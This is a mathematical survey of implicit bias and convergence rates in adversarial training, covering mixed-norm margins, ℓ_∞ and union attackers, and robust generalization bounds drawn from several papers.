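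In the optimality conditions, the factor $e^{\varepsilon\|\theta\|_p}$ cancels from every term, so the penalty strength λ equals ε times the clean loss at the minimizer. (Li and colleagues keep the factor in their formula for λ, apparently by mistake.) If ε is at least the ℓ_q norm of the average of the vectors y_i x_i, the penalty at least offsets any reduction in the clean loss. The minimizer is then θ = 0, which gives every input the same score.

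The convergence results below all assume that ε is less than γ_q.

### How the weights find the direction

Write u for u_{2,q}(ε) and γ for its margin γ_{2,q}(ε). By definition, u gives every training point a score of at least γ after any allowed perturbation, including perturbations that the attacker chose with some other classifier in mind. A gradient step adds a positive combination of perturbed points to the weights, so it always makes progress along u:

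$$-\nabla L(\theta)\cdot u\ \ge\ \gamma\,L(\theta)$$

Most of the proof depends on this inequality. It implies that the weights stay away from zero, where the loss is not differentiable because ‖θ‖_p is not. Li and colleagues then show that, with a small enough constant step size h, the loss after t steps is of order log²t/(h t γ²). The loss therefore goes to zero, which requires the weights to grow without limit.

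The direction comes from comparing two lengths. Let D be the total length of the path that the weights have travelled. The inequality implies that the gradient is at least γ times as long as the loss is large, so each step shrinks the loss by a factor of about e^(−γ × step length) or better. After t steps the loss is at most e^(C − γD), for some constant C, and every worst-case score is at least γD − C − log n. But the weight vector can't be longer than the path that led to it, so ‖θ‖_2 is at most D. Dividing the worst-case score by the length of θ gives

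$$\frac{\min_i s_i(\theta)}{\|\theta\|_2}\ \ge\ \gamma-\frac{C+\log n}{\|\theta\|_2}$$

As the weights grow, the left side approaches γ. Only u attains the largest mixed-norm margin, γ, so the direction of θ converges to u. The weights grow only like log t, which gives the rate of log n/log t.

Li and colleagues also give a more intuitive argument from the optimality conditions of the robust support vector machine. It is similar to the support-vector argument for clean training, but uses attacked points instead of clean ones. In the two-point example with ε = 0.25, the attacked points are (1/4, 0) and (1/4, 1/4), and the solution is (4, 0), which is 16 times the first plus zero times the second. This argument assumes that the direction converges, which the path-length argument proves.

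The classifier that training converges to has an ℓ_q margin of ε + γ/‖u‖_p, which is larger than ε. This follows from dividing the smallest clean score by ‖u‖_p.

The classifier can withstand the attack on the whole training set before its direction converges. Once the average loss is below 1/n, every point's loss is below 1, so every worst-case score is positive. By the bound on the loss, this takes on the order of n/(hγ²) steps, up to logarithmic factors. The slow logarithmic phase that follows improves only the Euclidean margin left after the attack.

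### Faster convergence under ℓ_2 attacks

For ℓ_2 attacks, adversarial training and clean training both approach the ordinary ℓ_2 maximum-margin classifier, so they differ only in how fast they converge.

Li and colleagues split θ into a part along the maximum-margin direction and a sideways part. If the support vectors span the whole space, the sideways part stays below a constant K, which depends on log n and on how the support vectors are spread. The error in direction is then about K divided by the length of θ, and that length is at least roughly

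$$\frac{1}{\gamma_2-\varepsilon}\,\log\!\left(\frac{h\,t\,(\gamma_2-\varepsilon)^2}{n^{1+1/\alpha}\log^2 t}\right)$$

where α is a positive number that measures the spread of the support vectors. For a fixed ε, this grows like log t. But the attack radius also appears in the denominator in front. If the attacker can almost reach the boundary, the attacked points stay barely correct, their losses stay large, and the weights grow much faster.

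So the trainer can fix the number of steps T in advance and choose ε so that γ_2 − ε is of order log T/√T. The weights then reach a length of order √T/log T, and the error in direction falls to about log T/√T. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.05 takes about 1/0.05² = 400 steps, whereas clean training would take about e^20, or half a billion.

Two details in the published theorem need correcting. The logarithm in the length bound is negative with the value of ε that Li and colleagues print, and zero with the slightly different value in their proof. An extra constant factor in γ_2 − ε makes it positive without changing the rate. They also state the rate for one minus the inner product of the two unit directions, but they calculate their iteration counts as if it applied to the distance between those directions. The rate does hold for the distance, which is the stronger result, because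 the term that weakens their bound, the inner product of the sideways part with the maximum-margin direction, is zero.

In practice, though, choosing ε this well requires knowing γ_2 almost exactly before training begins. If ε overshoots the threshold, the weights stop growing. Li and colleagues tried a less delicate setting, ε = 0.95γ_2, on four points in the plane. After 25,000 steps, adversarial training had reached a far lower clean loss than clean training and a direction closer to the limit, even though its step size was ten times smaller. Some speed-up in the clean loss is automatic, since the clean loss is the attacked loss multiplied by $e^{-\varepsilon\|\theta\|_2}$.

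### Why gradient steps matter

In concurrent work on ℓ_2 attacks, *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019) asked whether the gradient steps are essential. An alternative method could collect every adversarial example found so far and, in each round, fit any linear classifier that correctly classifies all the original points and collected examples. Keeping and fitting every example sounds like an advantage over gradient descent.

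It can be disastrously slow. Charles and colleagues take two opposite training points, each at distance γ_2 from the origin in d dimensions, and a target margin ρ no larger than ε. They prove that the trainer may keep choosing classifiers with a margin of at most ρ for as many as

$$\tfrac12\exp\!\Big(\frac{c\,(d-1)\,\rho^2}{(\gamma_2+\rho)^2}\Big)$$

rounds, where c is a fixed constant. The reason is geometric. An adversarial example against one poor classifier rules out only classifiers that point in a similar direction, and a high-dimensional sphere has room for exponentially many directions that are all far from each other. The trainer in this proof is as unlucky as possible, and a real solver would probably do better, but a perfect fit to all past adversarial examples is not by itself a guarantee.

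Charles and colleagues find that when each gradient step uses the current adversarial examples, the number of steps needed for a margin of ε is polynomial in 1/(γ_2 − ε). Clean gradient descent may need exponentially many steps in the same quantity. To illustrate the difference, when γ_2 − ε is 0.02, the square of 1/(γ_2 − ε) is 2,500, while its exponential is about 5 × 10^21. They prove a similar polynomial bound, with high probability, for stochastic gradient descent, which uses one random training point per step, if the trainer averages the weights over all steps.

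The difference arises because every gradient step on attacked points makes progress toward the maximum-margin direction, by the inequality in Li and colleagues' proof. An arbitrary separating classifier need not be aligned with that direction.

### Training as a game

Plain gradient steps shrink as the loss falls, so the weights grow slowly. Wang and colleagues analyse methods that divide each step by the current loss to keep the steps from becoming too small. Their proof treats training as a repeated game.

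Without an attacker, the game has two players. One chooses weights p_1 to p_n on the training points, which add up to 1, and wants the weighted average score to be low. The other chooses a classifier θ and wants it to be high, but pays a cost for large weights. For gradient descent, the payoff to the classifier's player is

$$\sum_i p_i\,y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i-\tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2$$

The best θ against a perfect opponent points in the maximum-margin direction. Each player uses an online learning algorithm, a rule for choosing a move in each round from what has happened so far. A player's regret is how much worse it did than with the best single move in hindsight. Let R be the sum of the two players' regrets, averaged over the rounds. Wang and colleagues prove that once R is at most γ_2²/4, the sum of all the classifiers played has a margin of at least

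$$\gamma_2-\frac{4R}{\gamma_2^2}$$

This turns a question about margins into one about regret, on which there is a large literature.

The gradient of the exponential loss, divided by the loss, is a weighted average of the training points, with weights proportional to e^(−score). A player in the game who balances favoring points with low scores against spreading its weights evenly would choose these same weights. With suitable step sizes, gradient descent and the game produce the same sequence of classifiers.

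For adversarial training, Wang and colleagues add n players to the game, one for each training point, to choose the perturbations. They prove a tighter regret bound because standard ones grow without limit in this larger game. After T steps, the shortfall from the largest mixed-norm margin is of order log n/T for attack norms above ℓ_1 and up to ℓ_2. With acceleration, which uses momentum from earlier steps, the shortfall is of order log n/T² for the same norms and log n/T for finite attack norms above ℓ_2. The error in direction is typically the square root of the shortfall in margin.

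The log n/T² rate matches the fastest known rate on clean data, so adversarial training is not inherently slower than clean training for linear classifiers under these attack norms. The earlier logarithmic rates had left this question open.

This list omits ℓ_∞, the most common attack norm. Feng and Paudice note that the analysis does not extend to it, and the shape of the ball suggests a reason. Fast regret bounds usually depend on each round resembling the last. A small change in the weights rotates the worst ℓ_2 perturbation only slightly, but the worst ℓ_∞ perturbation of an entry jumps by 2ε whenever its weight crosses zero. An ℓ_1 attack has the same problem, because the attacker moves the whole budget to another entry when a different weight becomes the largest.

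### Convergence under ℓ_∞ attacks

These jumps also cause a problem in the original proof. For ℓ_1 and ℓ_∞ attacks, Li and colleagues replace the dual norm with a smooth approximation. For ℓ_∞, they replace |θ_j| for each weight θ_j with √(θ_j² + μ), where μ is a small positive number. They prove convergence for every positive μ and then call it "natural to conclude" that the result holds at μ = 0. But the step size their proof allows shrinks to zero with μ, so the proof covers no positive step size at μ = 0.

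The same difficulty arises in a milder form when q is large but finite. The theorem for ℓ_q then requires a step size that contains the dimension raised to a large negative power. In one experiment, Li and colleagues used q = 1000 as a stand-in for ℓ_∞ on two-dimensional data, where their theorem would allow only steps below 10^−140. They used 0.1, and training converged in much the same way as with a true ℓ_∞ attack, so the restriction seems to come from the proof.

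Feng and Paudice removed it in 2026. They study the logistic loss under ℓ_∞ attacks, without smoothing, and prove that gradient descent converges to u_{2,∞}(ε) for any constant step size. After t steps, the distance between the direction of the weights and this limit is of order ln ln t/ln t, which is about 0.19 after a million steps, ignoring constants.

The proof again splits the weights into a part of length v along the limit direction and a sideways part r. At each step, at least one training point has a worst-case score of at most γv, where γ is now γ_{2,∞}(ε). The push from this point alone raises v by at least ½hγe^(−γv). It follows that e^(γv) grows by at least ½hγ² per step, and therefore

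$$v\ \ge\ \frac1\gamma\,\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{h\gamma^2}{2}\,t\Big)$$

For the sideways part, Feng and Paudice compare the weights with a moving reference point. Because the loss is convex, a gradient step brings the weights closer to any reference point with a lower loss, apart from an error of at most the squared length of the step. These errors have a finite sum, even for large steps. With reference points on the line through u_{2,∞}(ε), this limits r to about √(ln t), which gives an error of 1/√(ln t) in direction. Reference points with a small sideways part of their own reduce the limit to about ln ln t.

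They also show that the rate can't be improved in general, using the two-point example with ε = 0.25. The attacked points (1/4, 0) and (1/4, 1/4) both increase the first weight, v, which grows like 4 ln t. Only (1/4, 1/4) increases the second weight, w, by an amount proportional to e^(−(v+w)/4), or roughly e^(−w/4)/t. So e^(w/4) grows like the sum of 1/t, which is ln t, and w grows like 4 ln ln t. The ratio w/v is ln ln t/ln t, whatever the step size.

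But this example depends on ε being exactly 0.25, where the attack reduces the second entry of one point to exactly zero. At ε = 0.3, the attacked points become (0.2, −0.05) and (0.2, 0.2), which push the second weight in opposite directions. A short calculation shows that this weight settles near 4 ln 4, or about 5.5, and the error then falls like 1/ln t. The error also falls like 1/ln t at ε = 0.2, where only one attacked point stays relevant.

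### Comparing the rates

Feng and Paudice describe the earlier rate as 1/√(ln t), while Li and colleagues state log n/log t. Both are correct descriptions of the same theorem. Li and colleagues measure the error as one minus the inner product of the two unit directions, and for unit vectors a and b

$$\|a-b\|_2^2=2\,(1-a\cdot b)$$

An inner-product error of 1/ln t therefore corresponds to a distance of about 1/√(ln t). The newer rate of ln ln t/ln t is for the distance, so it improves on the older result even though ln ln t/ln t is larger than 1/ln t for large t.

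The table puts the results on one scale, the distance to the limit direction, and omits constants and the dependence on n. The rows for Wang and colleagues use the square-root rule.

| Method | Attack norm | Distance after T steps | At T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean gradient descent, almost every dataset | none | 1/ln T | 0.07 |
| Li and colleagues, ε tuned to T | ℓ_2 | ln T/√T | 0.014 |
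| Li and colleagues, fixed ε | ℓ_q, 1 < q < ∞ | 1/√(ln T) | 0.27 |
| Feng and Paudice | ℓ_∞ | ln ln T/ln T | 0.19 |
| Wang and colleagues, steps divided by the loss | ℓ_q, 1 < q ≤ 2 | 1/√T | 0.001 |
| Wang and colleagues, accelerated | ℓ_q, 1 < q ≤ 2 | 1/T | 0.000001 |
| Wang and colleagues, accelerated | ℓ_q, 2 < q < ∞ | 1/√T | 0.001 |

The constants can matter more than the formulas. In Feng and Paudice's proof, they grow steeply with the step size and the dimension.

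### A dataset on which the loss stays high

Some dependence on the dimension is unavoidable under ℓ_∞ attacks. On clean data, Wu and colleagues showed in 2024 that large steps can help. The loss may bounce around at first, but after some point it only falls, and with a step size proportional to T it reaches about 1/T² after T steps. Feng and Paudice prove that both parts of this can fail under attack. For any radius ε between 0 and 2 and any number of steps T above 64/ε, they construct a dataset on which the loss after T steps is at least

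$$\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{\varepsilon}{192}\Big)$$

for every constant step size.

The dataset is a single point with one large entry and a huge number of tiny ones:

$$x=\Big(2,\ \tfrac{1}{4T^2},\ \dots,\ \tfrac{1}{4T^2}\Big)$$

There are 16T⁴ tiny entries, so for T = 100 the point has about 1.6 billion dimensions. The attacker can change every tiny entry by many times its size, and the best classifier gives them no weight. But the first gradient step uses the clean point, so it gives each tiny entry a small positive weight. The attack then pushes these weights below zero, and the following step pushes them back up. Each weight has little effect alone, but the attacker's penalty is ε times the sum of all their absolute values.

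With large steps, the first entry contributes at most 4hT to the worst-case score, while the tiny entries together subtract at least hεT²/2, which is more than eight times as much. With small steps, the weight on the first entry is still too small at step T for the loss to be low. Feng and Paudice show that every step size leads to at least one of these problems. If training continues past T, the tiny weights keep crossing zero, and the loss rises infinitely often.

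This doesn't contradict their convergence theorem, because the dataset here changes with T. On any fixed dataset the loss still goes to zero, roughly like 1/t. For every T, the construction has one training point of length √5 and a mixed-norm margin of 2 − ε. So any bound that guarantees a small loss for gradient descent with a constant step size must depend on the dimension, not only on these quantities and the number of steps.

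The theorem is a weaker warning about practice than it sounds. For ε = 1, the lower bound on the loss is 0.005, compared with 0.69 at the start, and at a loss of 0.005 the classifier can still get a point right under attack. The theorem rules out a guarantee that the loss falls quickly in every case, but its data are very unlike images.

### Attackers with several balls

All four papers treat an attacker with a single norm ball, but for linear classifiers much of the theory seems to extend to the union attacker. The argument below is based on the published proofs but is not a published theorem.

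The union attacker's penalty is the larger of two scaled norms, which is itself a norm. Against a linear classifier, the union attacker is therefore equivalent to an attacker with a single ball, the convex hull of the two original balls. The robust support vector machine still has a unique solution when the union penalty replaces ε‖θ‖_p in its constraints. The threshold also still exists, as the point where no classifier has a positive worst-case score on all the training points. The inequality that guarantees progress toward the best direction assumes only one thing about the ball, that the attacker chooses from it.

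The simpler version of Feng and Paudice's argument, which gives a distance of 1/√(ln t), relies only on the convexity of the loss and on general facts about norms and their duals, so it should also work for the union penalty with any constant step size. If it does, training against the union attacker in the worked example, with an ℓ_∞ ball of radius 0.25 and an ℓ_1 ball of radius 0.4, would converge to (5, 3)/√34.

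A sum of norms is also a norm, so the same reasoning covers the full-sum attacker. In the worked example, though, this attacker defeats every linear classifier, so training is above the threshold and the loss is lowest at θ = 0.

The faster rates are harder to carry over. The union penalty has a kink wherever the two single-ball penalties are equal, even if both norms are smooth there. The curvature bounds used by Li and colleagues fail at such a kink, and the analysis by Wang and colleagues probably has problems there too. We can't expect training to avoid these kinks, because the best classifier against a union often has equal penalties, as (5, 3)/√34 does.

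The proof of the sharper rate, ln ln t/ln t, uses the fact that the dual norm of ℓ_∞ is piecewise linear. The penalty for a union of ℓ_1 and ℓ_∞ balls is also piecewise linear, so a similar proof looks possible. Adding an ℓ_2 ball to the union makes some of the pieces curved, and the proof would then need a new idea.

A trainer could also average the losses from both attacks on each example, instead of using only the more damaging attack. For a linear classifier, this should give the same weight direction, because the average is always between half the larger loss and the full larger loss, and a factor of two stops mattering as the weights grow.

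## What the proofs say about unseen data and neural networks

The convergence theorems apply only to training points. A classifier can withstand an attack on every training point and still misclassify new points under the same attack. The robust generalization gap is the difference between robust accuracy on the training data and on new data. In neural networks this gap is usually large. It often widens late in training, when robust test error rises while robust training error is still falling, a pattern called robust overfitting.

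### How the weight norm limits the gap

Learning theory bounds the gap using the flexibility of the set of classifiers available in training. A common measure of this flexibility is Rademacher complexity, which is how well the best classifier in the set can match random labels on the training points. A set that can match random labels can also fit chance patterns in the real data.

Suppose the set contains all linear classifiers with ‖θ‖_r at most W, and there are n training points with d entries each. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, start from an earlier result that an ℓ_q attack of radius ε adds at most this much to the complexity:

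$$\frac{\varepsilon W}{2\sqrt n}\,\max\!\big(d^{\,1/p-1/r},\,1\big)$$

The attacker subtracts the same penalty, ε‖θ‖_p, from every point's score. Under random labels these penalties mostly cancel, leaving about 1/√n of one penalty, which helps the classifier only half the time. The last factor converts the limit on ‖θ‖_r into the largest dual norm θ can have.

For an ℓ_∞ attack, the dual norm is ℓ_1, and the last factor is 1 if training keeps the ℓ_1 norm of the weights small. Gradient descent keeps only the ℓ_2 norm small, so the weights may be evenly spread and the factor is √d, about 55 for CIFAR-10. Controlling the ℓ_2 norm adds no such factor for ℓ_1 and ℓ_2 attacks.

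This had led earlier researchers to recommend keeping the attack's dual norm small. Tsilivis and colleagues point out that W depends on the choice of norm too. They assume that some linear classifier w*, the "teacher", labels every possible input correctly under attack. With w* scaled so that its worst-case scores are at least 1, they bound the robust test error of the maximum-margin classifier. For an ℓ_∞ attack, the bound is 2/√n times one of these quantities, plus a term for bad luck in the sample:

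$$\ell_1:\ \ \|w^*\|_1\Big(\max_i\|x_i\|_\infty\sqrt{2\log 2d}+\varepsilon\Big)\qquad\quad \ell_2:\ \ \|w^*\|_2\Big(\max_i\|x_i\|_2+\varepsilon\sqrt d\Big)$$

(The theorem in the main text has 1/(2√n) in place of 2/√n, but the proof supports only the larger factor.)

The ℓ_2 version of the bound uses the classic ratio of the data's radius to the margin, applied to an enlarged dataset in which a ball replaces each point. An attacked point has length at most ‖x_i‖_2 + ε√d. If the teacher has a mixed-norm margin of γ on all possible data, the teacher's scaled length is 1/γ. The bound becomes informative once n is well above the square of the ratio.

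### Sparse and dense problems

The norm that gives the better bound depends on how many non-zero entries the teacher and the inputs have. Tsilivis and colleagues compare four cases under an ℓ_∞ attack. A "dense" teacher or input has about d entries of ordinary size, and a "sparse" one has about k. The table omits constants and the common factor 1/√n.

| Teacher | Inputs | ℓ_1 bound | ℓ_2 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
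| dense | dense | d√(log d) + εd | d + εd |
| sparse | dense | k√(log d) + εk | √(kd) + ε√(kd) |
| dense | sparse | d√(log d) + εd | √(kd) + εd |
| sparse | sparse | k√(log d) + εk | k + ε√(kd) |

With a dense teacher and sparse inputs, the ℓ_2 bound is smaller than the ℓ_1 bound even under ℓ_∞ attacks, so the ℓ_1 norm is not always the right choice against them.

The harm from a mismatch is clearest in the last row, where only the attack separates the two norms. For example, take 3,072 entries, of which 12 equal 1 in the teacher and in each input. With the constants restored, the ℓ_2 quantity is 12 + 192ε and the ℓ_1 quantity is about 50 + 12ε. The ℓ_2 bound is better until the attack radius reaches about 0.21, after which the ℓ_1 bound is better.

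On images, the explicit attack terms are small relative to the input. At the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, ε√d is 1.74, while an image with every entry at one half has an ℓ2 norm of about 28. If these bounds explain why robust image classifiers generalize poorly, most of the effect has to come through the norm of w*, which must grow as the attack reduces the margin.

### Matching the optimizer to the attack

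Nobody has to impose these norms explicitly, because the optimizer favors one anyway. Tsilivis and colleagues study steepest descent in an ℓ_r norm, with the exponential loss and infinitesimally small steps. From any starting point, training on ℓ_q-attacked data maximizes the ratio

$$\frac{\min_i\big(y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i\big)-\varepsilon\|\theta\|_p}{\|\theta\|_r}$$

With r = 2, this ratio is the mixed-norm margin, which agrees with Li and colleagues. With r = 1, the method is coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step. Against an ℓ_∞ attack, p is also 1, so the ratio is the ordinary ℓ_∞ margin minus ε, and the best direction is the same for every ε. In the earlier two-point example, coordinate descent would approach the direction (1, 0) with or without an attacker, whereas gradient descent at ε = 0.1 approaches (0.936, 0.351).

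The mismatch is harmful at intermediate radii, but the choice of optimizer stops mattering when ε reaches γ_q, the largest radius at which the data are still separable. At that radius, any classifier that separates the balls has zero margin left in every norm.

Architecture can have the same effect as the optimizer. A diagonal linear network replaces each weight θ_j with the difference of two squares, a_j² − b_j². It can represent the same classifiers as before, but gradient descent now favors small values of a and b. The smallest value of a_j² + b_j² that produces θ_j is |θ_j|, reached when one of the two parameters has size √|θ_j| and the other is zero, so a small ℓ_2 norm on the parameters means a small ℓ_1 norm on the weights. The proven result is weaker than the one for coordinate descent. If the loss goes to zero, a and b converge in direction to a point that satisfies the first-order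 optimality conditions of the margin problem over a and b. That problem is not convex, so such a point need not be the optimum, although Tsilivis and colleagues believe that it is.

They tested all three methods on synthetic data under ℓ_∞ attacks, training at fractions of the ℓ_∞ margin that coordinate descent had found on clean data. When the teacher had four non-zero weights and the inputs were dense, coordinate descent and the diagonal network generalized better than gradient descent on clean data, and their lead grew at a quarter of the maximum radius. When the teacher was dense and the inputs were very sparse, coordinate descent lost its advantage, as the bounds predict.

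When both teacher and inputs were dense, the three methods generalized about equally well on clean data, but under attack their robust generalization gaps differed by more than 20 percentage points when training data were scarce. This difference was the most striking result in the simulations. The bounds had predicted roughly equal gaps, but they are upper bounds, so the difference does not contradict them.

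The choice of optimizer affects robustness in neural networks, but practitioners can't rely on the linear theory to choose one. Tsilivis and colleagues compared gradient descent with sign descent, which moves every parameter by the same amount. In a linear model, sign descent keeps the largest weight small, which is a poor match for an ℓ_∞ attack. But in networks with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST images of 2s and 7s with ε = 0.2, sign descent beat gradient descent by 4.11 points of robust test accuracy on average over three runs. It also avoided robust overfitting, although both methods reached 100% robust training accuracy. In convolutional networks, gradient descent did better, and its advantage grew with fewer training images or a larger perturbation radius.

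### Noisy labels

The bounds above need a teacher that is never wrong. Real datasets contain mislabelled and ambiguous examples, and Zou, Frei and Gu (2021), in *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise*, allow for them. They make no assumption about how labels relate to inputs. Let OPT be the lowest robust error that any linear classifier can achieve on the whole distribution, for the given attack. They prove that adversarial training finds a classifier with a robust error of at most the following, up to constants and logarithms:

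| Training loss | ℓ_2 attack | ℓ_∞ attack |
|---|---|---|
| convex, such as the logistic loss | √OPT | d^(1/4) √OPT + d^(1/2) OPT |
| sigmoidal (levels off for bad mistakes) | OPT | d^(1/4) OPT |

The square root comes from a trade-off in the convex loss. Large weights make the loss small on points that the classifier gets right, but the loss on points it gets wrong grows in proportion to the weights. With weights of size 1/a, the wrong points add about OPT/a to the average loss. Points within a distance a of the boundary still have a substantial loss, and they add about a if the inputs are not concentrated there. The total is smallest when a = √OPT. A sigmoidal loss removes the trade-off because it limits the loss on each wrong point.

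For an ℓ_∞ attack, we scale the weights to have an ℓ_1 norm of 1. Their ℓ_2 norm can then be as small as 1/√d, so the share of points with scores below a can be as large as √d·a. Choosing a so that OPT/a equals √d·a makes both equal to d^(1/4)√OPT, the first term in the table.

If OPT is 1% and the inputs have 3,072 entries, the convex guarantee is about 10% for ℓ_2 but above 100% for ℓ_∞, which is uninformative. The sigmoidal guarantee for ℓ_∞ is about 7%. The exact factor in the sigmoidal guarantee for ℓ_∞ is d^(1/4) times the square root of the best classifier's ℓ_2 norm, where the classifier is again scaled to have an ℓ_1 norm of 1. This factor is 1 when the best weights are evenly spread and rises to d^(1/4) when only one weight is non-zero. This fits the analysis of Tsilivis and colleagues, in which gradient descent does worse as the dimension grows if the correct solution is sparse.

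The proofs assume that the inputs satisfy "anti-concentration", which means that their density when projected onto any plane stays below a fixed limit. Gaussian data with equal variance in all directions satisfy this. Images probably do not satisfy it with a useful constant, because they vary very little in many directions and their density is therefore high there. But Zou and colleagues note that without some assumption about the inputs, no efficient algorithm can get within a constant factor of the best error, even when there is no attacker.

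### Several attacks at once

Tsilivis and colleagues consider one ball at a time, but a similar short argument extends their complexity bound to the union attacker. The union attacker's penalty is the largest of the single-ball penalties, and it is also the same for every training point. The random labels therefore cancel it as they do for a single ball, and the extra complexity is the largest of the single-ball terms.

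This changes the advice about norms. With radii of 8/255 in ℓ_∞, 0.5 in ℓ_2 and 12 in ℓ_1, weights with an ℓ_2 norm of 1 can incur penalties of up to 1.74, 0.5 and 12, respectively. Weights with an ℓ_1 norm of 1 can incur up to 0.03, 0.5 and 12. The ℓ_1 ball gives the largest maximum penalty in both cases. Since the teacher's ℓ_1 norm is never smaller than its ℓ_2 norm, controlling the ℓ_1 norm instead of the ℓ_2 norm no longer improves the attack term. Coordinate descent may be a good choice against an ℓ_∞ attacker, but the bound gives no such reason to use it against the union of the three balls.

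Xiao, Qin and colleagues (2022) analyze several norms directly in *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis*, using a different tool, stability. A training algorithm is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the result. This keeps its loss on new data close to its training loss.

They analyse stochastic gradient descent on the average of the losses under ℓ_1, ℓ_2 and ℓ_∞ attacks. After T steps of size α, the expected generalization gap and the expected distance from the lowest possible training loss are at most

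$$\frac{2L^2T\alpha}{n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{D^2}{2T\alpha}+\frac{L^2\alpha}{2}$$

where L limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, and D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. Longer training fits the attacked training data better but weakens the guarantee for new data.

The bounds hold only if the step size is small enough. The limit depends on a constant β, which measures how abruptly the gradient can change and differs between attacks. If all attacks share one step size, it can be at most 1 divided by the average β. Xiao and colleagues give each attack its own step size, up to 1/β for that attack. If the three constants are 1, 1 and 10, the shared step size can be at most 0.25, while the separate ones can average 0.7. Larger steps help when training has to be short, for instance to avoid robust overfitting.

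But unequal steps weight the attacks unequally, so training no longer minimizes the average loss. This adds an error term that is proportional to how much the step sizes differ and doesn't shrink with more data or more steps. The new bound is better only if the gain from larger steps outweighs this error.

A linear classifier shows where the bias leads. In practice nobody knows the β values, so the algorithm sets each attack's step size in inverse proportion to the current loss under that attack. With the exponential loss, an attack with penalty P_q multiplies the clean loss by e^(P_q). A step weighted by inverse losses therefore follows the gradient of

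$$\log L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+\text{average of the penalties } P_q$$

This is the log-loss against a full-sum attacker whose radii are divided by the number of attacks. In the two-point example with an ℓ_∞ ball of radius 0.25 and an ℓ_1 ball of radius 0.4, the best direction for this objective is (7, 5)/√74, which has a margin of 0.203 against the union attacker. The best possible margin against the union attacker is 0.214, in the direction (5, 3)/√34, and plain averaging should converge to that direction.

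Neural networks show a similar pattern. On CIFAR-10, replacing plain averaging with the weighting raised average accuracy over the three attacks from 56.9% to 59.2% and union accuracy from 43.3% to 46.1%. A method that trains directly against the union had lower average accuracy (57.5%) than the weighting did, but slightly higher union accuracy (47.0%).

The theorem probably does not explain these gains, because it assumes that the loss is convex in the weights, which is false for neural networks, and that its gradient changes smoothly. Xiao and colleagues show that smoothness fails even for linear regression, where the loss for training against several attacks has the kinks of each attack's loss. The theorem also concerns the average loss over the attacks. With three attacks, the union attacker's loss is at most three times that average, which is a weak limit when the average error is already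 40%.

Later work on stability connects these kinks to robust overfitting. *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training* (Tian and Mao, 2025) derives bounds for training with projected gradient attacks and attributes robust overfitting to the sign function that these attacks use. The sign function also makes ℓ_∞ perturbations jump, which complicated the convergence proofs for linear classifiers.

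### Adversarial training of deep networks

For networks, the proofs about where training ends up are weaker. They cover homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a positive number c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. Fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms are an example. (A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.)

Lyu and Zhu (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, study such networks under ℓ_2 and ℓ_∞ attacks, including both single-step attacks and projected gradient ascent. In the limit of infinitesimal steps, the direction of the parameters converges to a KKT point of the problem

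$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,f(x_i';\theta)\ge 1\ \text{ for all } i$$

where f is the network's output and x_i' is the adversarial example made from x_i. This has the same form as the robust support vector machine. As Tsilivis and colleagues restate the theorem, it requires the training loss to reach zero in the limit and the attack's perturbations to stay the same when all the parameters are scaled up together.

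A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum. The linear version of the problem is convex, so its KKT point is the best solution. The network version can have many KKT points, and some are not locally optimal. The constraints also apply only to the adversarial examples that the attack finds. If projected gradient ascent misses a worse perturbation, the network can satisfy every constraint and still fail against it.

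The scaling condition seems to allow a union attacker. Scaling the parameters multiplies the scores of all candidate perturbations by the same factor, so the attacker's choice among the balls doesn't change. A version of the theorem for several norms therefore looks plausible, though it would have the same two weaknesses.

Lyu and Zhu prove a stronger result for deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together with no non-linear step between them. On separable data, the product of the matrices converges in direction to the maximum-margin classifier of the unattacked data. This appears to conflict with the theorem of Li and colleagues, in which ℓ_q adversarial training of a linear classifier leads to a different direction, u_{2,q}(ε).

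The deep linear result is consistent with the rest of the theory for ℓ_2 attacks, but it can't hold for ℓ_∞ attacks in general. For L layers to produce a weight vector θ, their squared parameters must sum to at least L‖θ‖_2^(2/L). The shortest θ therefore also needs the smallest sum, so the margin problem for a deep linear network has the same solution as the one for a single layer, u_{2,q}(ε). This is the original maximum-margin direction under an ℓ_2 attack, but generally not under an ℓ_∞ attack. In the two-point example, the ℓ_∞ attack changed the best direction from (2, 1)/√5 to (1, 0).

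Fully connected layers matter in this argument because the diagonal networks of Tsilivis and colleagues are also deep and linear, but in them the ℓ_2 norm on the parameters corresponds to an ℓ_1 norm on the weights.

### When a large margin is not robust

For a linear classifier, the margin is a distance in input space, so maximizing it is a way to maximize robustness. For a neural network, the margin problem instead minimizes the size of the parameters, and a network with small parameters can still have a decision boundary very close to the data.

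*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, clean training and ℓ_2 attacks. The inputs have length √d and are nearly orthogonal. The paper first shows that a robust network exists, with one hidden unit per training example and a negative bias that makes each unit output zero on all the other examples. Changing the predicted label of any training example then takes a perturbation of length proportional to √d, the same order as the distances between inputs.

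They then show that every KKT point of the clean margin problem is far less robust. If each label has a fixed share of the m training examples, a perturbation of length about √(d/m) changes the predicted label of every example. The perturbation is a multiple of the sum of y_i x_i, subtracted from the positive examples and added to the negative ones.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 exactly orthogonal inputs in 3,072 dimensions, each of length about 55. The robust network withstands perturbations up to length 13.9, but half the sum of its squared parameters is about 1,000, because each unit contributes about 1. Another network could fit the same data with two hidden units that together compute a linear function, with weights equal to the sum of y_i x_i divided by d. Half the sum of its squared parameters is 1.14, but a perturbation of length 1.75 can flip any label. Sharing weights between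 examples keeps this sum small, and it lets one small perturbation act on all the examples at once. The trained network may differ from this one, but the theorem shows that it has the same weakness.

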